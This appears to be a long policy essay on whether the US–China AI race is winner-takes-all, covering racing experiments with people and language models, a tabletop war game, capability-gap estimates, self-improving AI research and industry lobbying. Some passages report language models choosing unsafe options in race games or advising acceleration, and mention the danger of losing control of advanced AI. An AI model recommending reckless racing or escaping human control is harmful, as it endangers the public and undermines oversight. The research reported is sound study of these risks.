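At a maximum risk of 10%, both players do slightly better if both are unsafe, so there is no dilemma. At 60% the game is a stag hunt, and a player needs to be about 68% confident that the rival will be safe for safety to be the better choice. At 90% it is still a stag hunt, but 3% confidence is enough.

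On these figures, people should have been far more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players could change their choice every round, and one more unsafe round than the rival was enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe round earns 103 points on average at a maximum risk of 60% and 99 at 90%, compared with only 59 for a tie. The higher maximum therefore hardly reduces the temptation to get ahead, at least if the rival doesn't respond.

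Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants chose unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk of losing everything was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90%. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict their behaviour. Because people hardly adjusted, the higher maximum made winners more likely to lose everything. For a winner who chose unsafe 56% of the time, that chance was about 34% at a maximum of 60% and about 50% at a maximum of 90%.

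Participants chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%. The researchers added this version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference of 8 percentage points between the two versions may therefore reflect who played as well as how much risk they faced. After the first round, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

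The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In one statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But the researchers had not predicted this link in advance, and it doesn't prove that players were copying each other, since some pairs may have been more reckless throughout. In a model that accounted for differences in recklessness between pairs, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

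The evidence is even weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just made safe choices, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, a result that barely reached statistical significance. But when a player had just made an unsafe choice, being further ahead was estimated to make another unsafe choice slightly more likely. These results don't justify concluding that China, as the country behind, will take more risks than the United States.

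Matching a rival's last move is the behaviour most likely to carry over to governments, since it resembles the security dilemma. But the participants had about 20 minutes, a few pounds at stake and no way to talk to their rivals. They also competed for a prize about five times as large as everything else they could earn in a typical race. Because this design led players to believe that the winner takes nearly everything, the experiment can't show what would happen if they stopped believing it. Every participant also saw the rival's earnings and position, so we can't tell how much that information mattered.

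### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a team that included both experimenters, later had language models play the same race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, each of seven models played against a copy of itself, and the team compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people. They also sorted the human players into four types. The last column shows how many players most resembled the cautious type.

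| Players | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Cautious type |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | 0–2% |

People varied much more than any one model. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar games, they found 11 patterns, and people produced all of them. All the Claude Opus 5 games that they compared fell into two patterns, both of which began with both players choosing safe. A crisis simulation that used copies of one model would therefore show a much narrower range of behaviour than people would produce.

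A model can match the human average without thinking like a person. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but no single factor predicted its choices well. The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices, while the distance between the players was the best predictor of GPT-5-nano's. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the maximum risk, which people largely ignored.

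A model may also make a valid choice without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the players' new positions after a round only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but researchers should still check that a model understands a game before treating its choices as a strategy.

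The models were also sensitive to small changes in the instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. This looks like the effect of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han reported in people. When the prompt described the head of the company as someone with a strong taste for risk, the model was unsafe more often in both positions and the order reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading.

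### Language models as advisers

Governments may ask language models for advice on decisions about AI, so it matters what the models recommend. *GT-HarmBench* tests their recommendations with written scenarios instead of a repeated race. It starts from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI. GPT-5.1, a language model, picked out 604 in which several parties' choices affect one another and matched each with the games it might resemble. A typical danger matched three games, which supports the earlier point that the type of danger doesn't determine the game.

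GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario for each match, with payoffs between −10 and 10, and the designers kept the 1,535 scenarios that the model rated realistic and correctly structured. Two people classified 30 scenarios without seeing the payoffs and agreed with each other on 26. This suggests that readers can recognise the games in the scenarios, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 chose the right game for each danger.

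Fifteen models played each scenario against copies of themselves, without communicating. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Game | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |

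Across all the scenarios, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. A player who cares only about its own payoff would never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the 47% rate there is fairly high. The stag hunt result is more worrying, because mutual cooperation was both sides' first choice and they still failed to reach it 43% of the time.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the cooperative outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. In the autonomous weapons scenario, Claude advised the defence minister to accept limits and Grok advised him to accelerate. Two governments with different AI advisers could therefore receive opposite advice about the same negotiation. Pairing different models lowered the overall success rate by 6 percentage points.

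The models' answers also depended on how the designers presented the problem. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less common in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When the designers removed the story and left only the payoffs, models chose the uncooperative equilibrium in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A ministry that gives its adviser a table of payoffs may therefore get more competitive advice than one that describes the people at risk, even if the strategic problem is the same.

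The designers tested five remedies, including messages, binding contracts and a trusted mediator, by describing them in the prompt to six of the models. The mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts, because a model that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. An agreement that reassures one side can therefore encourage it to exploit the other.

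These results show what models recommend, which may differ from what governments do. A minister can reject a model's advice, and a model in a test doesn't answer to voters, generals or allies. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. The benchmark didn't compare advisers that weigh the gap between two countries with advisers that don't, so it can't show how rivalry itself affects the advice.

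### Role-playing the race

Role-playing games include some of what these experiments leave out, such as secrecy, domestic politics and the chance to negotiate. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually representing the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years, in which a team decides how to use its research capacity and takes up to two policy actions, in public or in secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice. As the game goes on, AI advances towards a level that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

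Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about dangers from AI. Twenty-one of the in-person games were in Britain, seven were in the United States and none was in China. Westerners therefore often had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave.

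The facilitators don't count how many games had races or agreements. They describe the frequencies only loosely:

| Event | Frequency in the facilitators' account |
|---|---|
| Companies race when their research is public | Almost always |
| The two states compete directly | A large minority of games |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the front-runner | Quite a few games |
| The sides agree to slow down or develop the AI jointly | Few games |
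| At least one party breaks such an agreement | Usually |
| A team delays a finished system because of safety concerns | Never |

The last row is striking because the facilitator offered this choice in almost all the games, often to players who had been warning others about safety. Some games did include an earlier pause, and these often ended better. Last-minute talks usually failed. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the best chances came from trust built over years and from treaties with thorough verification. They also came to believe that each government needs a guarantee that it will keep its autonomy if the other finishes first. Without one, the side behind could see the other's success as a threat to its existence and attack, even if the leader had been very careful about safety.

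In some of the games, a side that was about to lose attacked, as Katzke and Futerman had feared. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI in the final turn, which complicates the idea of a single winner.

The frequencies are poor evidence about the real world. They come from the memories of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper, and written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators shared lessons as they went along, so their impressions are not independent. More complete records would help only a little. If, for example, five games had produced an agreement and a party had broken it in four, the true rate of cheating in the game could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

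Even an exact rate would apply only to the game, not to governments, because the rules influence what players do. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected, and made governments fall behind companies unless the governments acted early. After the sides made an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to break it, which may have prompted some players to cheat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, so the races can't be evidence that players would bring a zero-sum attitude to it.

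A game of this kind can still reveal a sequence of events that planners had overlooked, such as a theft of AI models that undoes a negotiated agreement. One game is enough to show that people can reach such an outcome through steps that seem reasonable to them. To learn whether rivalry makes such a sequence more likely, the facilitators would need to randomly assign similar players to two versions of the game, one in which teams win by finishing ahead of the others and one in which each team is scored only on its own security and prosperity.

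## Whether the leader in AI takes all

Fernández Domingos and Han designed their race so that the winner took nearly everything. The first step of the claim is that Washington and Beijing believe the real AI race works the same way. If they are right, their rivalry is a response to the facts rather than a mistake.

A single winner takes a market or contest when three conditions hold: the largest supplier gets cheaper or better as it grows, rivals find its product hard to copy, and being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. AI meets the first condition at least in part, because a company pays to train a model once, however many customers it serves. The dispute is mostly about the other two.

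### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. (People can use a closed model only through its developer.) In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the gap at three months.

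Two government bodies run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models in five fields, and in May it put DeepSeek V4-Pro eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about level overall with an OpenAI model six months older. The newest of these measurements, from October, also covers hacking and appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings.

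| Source | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, overall | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models and closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |

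The gap neither closed nor widened much over that year, although the tests differ too much to rule out a small change in either direction. If the lead were strongly self-reinforcing, it should have grown.

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 was only two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that nobody outside the agency could have trained on. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's unpublished software test, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

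Percentage gaps are therefore hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading American model scored 65 on another index and the leading Chinese model scored 47, which is 28% lower. That index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

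A gap measured in months is easier to grasp, but it also depends on a choice of which US model to compare with. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 scored 150 and five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. It was thus five or eight months behind, depending on the comparison, and its margin of error covers both US scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines to the Chinese and US models and measure the distance between them, though this can hide a sudden change in the trend.

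Epoch counts 17 changes of lead on its index between February 2024 and June 2026. The top score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. All four changes were between American companies. This turnover is good evidence that no company can hold the lead for long, but it is compatible with a steady lead for the United States.

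### How a follower keeps up

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind. The companies can distil American models, copy proven methods, and train on the same specialised data and practice tasks at lower cost. Spies can also steal secrets or the models themselves.

The savings appear to be large. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index in January 2026, close to GPT-5's 150 in August 2025. Epoch tentatively estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training computing grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, an elevenfold difference should produce a gap of about 16 points, but the actual gap was 2. Five months of ordinary progress in methods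 would explain only about 3 of the missing 14 points. The rest may come from imitation or from Moonshot's own engineering, which these figures can't separate.

Releasing models openly spreads capability further, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST (2025), the American standards agency. Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier.

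Imitation doesn't transfer every ability equally well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model was much worse at hacking than the best American models, though strong elsewhere. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. Tom's Hardware reports that stronger defences against distillation and tighter rules on renting chips could widen the gap to nine months. Tests of released models would also understate the American lead if American companies kept their best models for internal use.

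### Whether a lead can feed itself

The best argument for a single winner is that AI has begun to do AI research. A company with the best model could use it to build a better one and move further ahead. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

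These figures show that AI contributes to research, but not whether the contribution is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. The process sustains itself if

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

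They set the first term at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, the same figure as for computing. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on Epoch's index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

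The actual increase appears to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

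The margin may be smaller than it looks. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and if the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine points, the gain per point would just reach the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average. But research effort has probably grown faster in 2026, and allowing for that would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the process doesn't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

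Even if AI starts to speed up its own development, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, however good that step becomes. Shortages of chips for experiments, data or human judgement could limit progress in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues also expect progress to speed up first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and perhaps not in the broader abilities that an economy or an army needs.

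Acceleration alone would not lengthen the lead. If China went through the same process four months after the United States with the same resources, it would reach each level four months later, however fast both were moving. The lead would lengthen only if the process worked better for the leader, or if the leader used those months to obstruct its rival.

Having more chips could help the United States keep its lead in AI. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. So far the United States leads by only about six and a half months, partly because China has plenty of talented researchers. But if AI systems do the research, the number of researchers will depend on the number of chips. A shortage of computing power would then slow the acceleration of AI progress everywhere but make the American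 lead more durable.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, points to near-monopolies at every level of the AI supply chain and argues that only the United States and China can hope to secure the whole chain. He concludes that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for those two, while other countries can manage with open models that catch up within months. But China makes most of those models. If quick imitation lets Austria or Kenya keep up, it should let China keep up too, unless self-improving AI or a lack of chips prevents it.

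### What a few months are worth

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a four-month lead in algorithms is equivalent to having 44% more computing power, which a rival could make up for by buying more chips. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would be equivalent to having 39 times as much computing power, and no rival could buy enough chips to make up for that.

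A small difference on an index can also mean a large difference in practice. CAISI's ratings imply that on a task where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of success, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time. If a job required ten such steps to all succeed, DeepSeek V4 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing it, and GPT-5.5 would have roughly a 1 in 2 chance.

What the leader can do before its rival catches up also matters. Four months is too short to build a chip factory or re-equip a navy, but it may be long enough to find the flaws in a widely used program and fix or exploit them.

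### Profit, military advantage and control

The companies' revenues look closest to a winner-takes-all result. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. But this is partly because most of the Chinese companies give their best models away, and the people who use a model also benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which AI chatbots were worth much more to consumers than the companies earned in revenue.

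American businesses already benefit from Chinese models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. Most of the shops worked fully, but building one cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. It cost $4.35 with an OpenAI budget model, so Chinese models are not the only cheap ones. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

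That switch was easy, which suggests that customers are not locked in. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models can now do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. When an American company leaves an American supplier for a Chinese one, the supplier loses a sale, but the company that switched saves money. If it runs a free open-weight model on its own servers, the Chinese developer may earn nothing at all. In commerce, then, one country's gain is the other's loss only when they compete for market share, and both gain from using AI.

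Military advantage is much closer to zero-sum, because a weapon's value depends on what the other side has. Späth reports that an American targeting system that uses Claude helped planners choose over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. In tests, 20 people with the system matched a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. A rival army that far behind would be in serious danger. But such systems also need sensors, data and trained staff, so a few months' lead in models is only part of the advantage.

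Second place also has military value. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, a model six to seven months behind the leading models, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A country that leads in AI can still suffer such attacks. The two countries also share some defensive gains, since a repaired browser protects its users in both. Neither country gains from an accidental war.

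Decisive control means the power to stop the rival from ever catching up. One side's gain would then be the other's loss, provided the winner could control its own AI. If it couldn't, both countries would lose, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Decisive control would probably require self-sustaining acceleration, a way to prevent imitation and enough time to turn better software into physical power. Nobody has shown that all three conditions will be met, but Cunningham and colleagues think that under rapid acceleration, small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power.

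Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* observes that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like. This uncertainty matters because even a small chance of decisive control can dominate a government's calculations. Suppose a government values an ordinary lead at 1 and decisive control at 100. A 5% chance of decisive control is worth 5, or five times the ordinary lead, so the government could reasonably race for it even if it is probably impossible to achieve. But the government would also have to count the danger of losing control of the AI. If that were as likely as decisive control, and as bad as decisive control is good, the two would cancel out and leave only the ordinary lead to race for.

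## Who gains from rivalry at home, and what talk of a race does

A government that races may be weighing the prize and the danger for its whole country. It may also be responding to companies, ministries and voters at home, some of whom gain from rivalry even if the country loses. The argument that such groups keep the rivalry going has four steps:

1. Rivalry gives a government reasons to offer companies subsidies, lighter regulation, public contracts and protection from imports.
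2. Most of these benefits go to a few companies and agencies, and each gains enough to pay for lobbying.
3. The costs, such as higher prices and weaker safety rules, fall on hundreds of millions of people, few of whom lose enough to organise against them.
4. Politicians therefore hear mostly from the groups that gain, so the rivalry can continue even if both countries lose by it.

In a hypothetical example, a policy each year costs 250 million American adults $20 each and brings ten companies $300 million each. The public loses $5 billion and the companies gain $3 billion, a net loss of $2 billion. Yet each company could spend almost $300 million a year defending the policy and still profit from it, while a voter who spent a day fighting it would probably lose more than $20 worth of time.

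Domestic pressure can change the game much as concern about the gap does. In the earlier stag hunt, a government that doesn't care about the gap (ψ = 0) needs to be 67% confident of its rival's restraint before it holds back. If racing also brings it *b* points of support at home, the required confidence becomes (2 + *b*)/3, which is 83% with a bonus of half a point and 100% with a bonus of 1. With a larger bonus, the government races whatever its rival does, even if its leaders are persuaded that AI isn't a zero-sum contest.

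### What American companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan and received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI (2025) sent proposals on 13 March that included several of the benefits listed above, and it linked each benefit to China.

| What OpenAI wanted | How it brought in China |
|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | States had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones |
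| Freedom to train on copyrighted material | Chinese companies probably have the same data already and are unlikely to respect copyright |
| Help with sales abroad and bans on Huawei chips | Other countries should build on American systems instead of Chinese ones |
| Faster construction of data centres and power supply | China can quickly marshal energy, data, talent and money |
| More government use of AI | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces |

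OpenAI also proposed that companies could volunteer their models for federal testing in return for protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, described the exemption as part of the incentive to take part (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Some of these arguments have merit. California can fine a company in San Francisco more easily than one in Hangzhou, so its rules can put American companies at a disadvantage. But a matching Chinese rule would remove that disadvantage, so the argument supports an agreement with China as much as it supports leaving American companies alone. OpenAI would want cheap data, quick permits and government contracts even if China had no AI industry, so its requests are weak evidence of whether it believes in the race.

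Other companies and business groups made similar requests. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found that the submissions converged on infrastructure, federal pre-emption of state laws and export controls. In its submission, Anthropic asked for strict controls on chips and for tests of whether models threaten national security, according to The Cairo Review.

The plan that followed in July 2025 says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", as quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). It directs federal agencies to remove rules that slow AI development and speed up permits for data centres, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. The plan also discourages state regulation and calls for the government to buy more AI, especially for the military.

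The plan therefore gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for, but this doesn't prove that the company's lobbying worked. Trump had already made "global dominance" in AI official policy in an executive order of January 2025, and OpenAI quoted the order at the top of its submission. The company may partly have been telling the government what it wanted to hear. The plan also couldn't grant OpenAI's largest request, because only Congress can override state laws. Perry World House notes that Republicans in Congress had tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

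Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the fullest case that industry shaped the policy. It points out that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Sam Altman and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and that several of Trump's AI officials came from investment firms and AI companies. These ties make influence plausible, though officials from the industry might share its views without any lobbying. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also supported two of the research groups it credits with shaping the Biden administration's chip controls.

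### China as an argument against regulation

American companies have cited competition with China to oppose proposed rules since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but its opponents had also made other arguments, so it is unclear how much the one about China mattered. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. Its aims included opposing policies that would help China achieve superiority in AI.

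Officials make the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. A White House adviser later said the government was considering safety tests for AI before release. About a month after that, in June 2026, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks attacked the idea, saying that "an FDA for AI", meaning approval like that required for new medicines, could make the United States lose the race to China (*People around the world see a winner on AI*).

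Military suppliers have cited China to argue for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's requested AI budget rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. China's military build-up could explain the budget increase just as well as lobbying could.

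Trump has been more consistent about the race than about regulation. In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump said that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that wouldn't happen, though he accepted that some regulation might be needed (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026)). Before meeting Xi Jinping later that month, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

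Reports differ on what Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has him opposing any form of "robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has him opposing "globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out strict American rules as well as international ones, while the second leaves room for Congress to act.

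### Companies that lose from rivalry

Three days before that speech, Trump's government issued a strict new rule requiring American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 330 top Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. Nvidia has long called export controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted tighter controls.

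The chip trade has divided the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the rule for months, with support from the secretary of state and the trade representative, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted looser restrictions (L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026)). Asked about the split, Trump said that neither view was right or wrong.

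The rule came out just after Nvidia lost its most influential advocate. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). She had led a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the scandal caused the rule. Bessent's long campaign suggests that the scandal may only have settled an existing argument. Either way, a country whose chip policy depends on which officials and companies influence the president doesn't have a single fixed ψ.

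This history fits the political-economy argument better than it may seem. Chip policy has swung back and forth because there are large, organised interests on both sides. Rules on AI safety have fewer wealthy supporters, and an incident channel with China has almost none, since no company makes money from one. If the argument is right, trade should survive rivalry better than joint safety work does.

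The AI companies' call for a slower pace is harder to explain. Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's proposal, although all three run companies that should gain from racing if the argument is right. A sceptic could reply that a slower pace protects companies already ahead. Outside evaluators would burden small competitors more, and the chip controls Amodei wants would still hold back Chinese companies. The proposal is consistent with both sincere fear and self-interest. Anthropic's delay of its next training run is better evidence of sincerity, because its competitors didn't have to stop.

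### Interests in China

Chinese companies lobby less openly, so their influence is harder to trace. China's chip industry has the clearest interest in separation. When Washington stops Nvidia from selling in China, Huawei gains customers, just as it would if Beijing banned imports. American supporters of export controls and Chinese chipmakers therefore want some of the same things. Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because otherwise China would have more reason to build its own.

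Chinese AI developers have the opposite interest, since they want the best chips available. Local governments competing for investment and companies seeking subsidies also have a reason to present their projects as contributions to self-reliance. This is an inference from their interests, and nobody has shown how much it affects national policy.

Beijing's stated goals allow for rivalry but put less emphasis on a single winner. Its 2025 AI+ plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition", as Perry World House notes, but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The plan is mostly about spreading AI through the economy. China's chief economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries could use at once. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does promise, in cautious language, to explore paths to general AI.

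In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao rejects the zero-sum view and argues that talk of a race rewards speed over safety and makes it hard for politicians to propose cooperation without seeming to concede an advantage. The essay recommends joint exercises, exchanges on safety testing and ways to communicate about incidents, but not slower development. Xiao works at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua, a state university in Beijing, so the essay may reflect what Chinese institutions want foreigners to hear as much as what decision-makers think.

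That combination suits a country that is behind. If AI isn't a zero-sum contest, the United States has less reason to withhold chips, and if nobody slows down, China can keep trying to catch up. *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan as containment, and China's foreign ministry said Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far with the November chip rule. Opposing zero-sum thinking can serve a country's interests, just as talk of a race can.

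### Whether talk of a race fulfils itself

Many critics argue that talk of a race helps to cause one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) made an early version of this argument and distinguished the dangers of the talk from those of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. It accepted that the talk also reflected real changes, including the goals China had announced in 2017. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American defence think tank CNAS, added that the idea of an arms race rests on a mistaken view of the risks and creates new ones. The AI Now Institute identified the technology industry and the American defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the idea, and *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) criticised the anti-Chinese racial rhetoric used in talk of a race.

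By 2025 The Cairo Review was describing the arms race as a self-fulfilling prophecy that was starting to come true. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays published by the Bennett School of Public Policy in June 2026, warns that the idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself come true. In one of the essays, the historian Lawrence Freedman shows how domestic pressures can lock states into competition as firmly as real strategic need. These critiques share ideas and sometimes authors, so the agreement among them is less impressive than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article.

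Talk of a race can be a self-fulfilling prophecy only if it changes what people in one country believe, those beliefs change its policy, and the rival responds by racing when it otherwise would not have. An anecdote supports the last step. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

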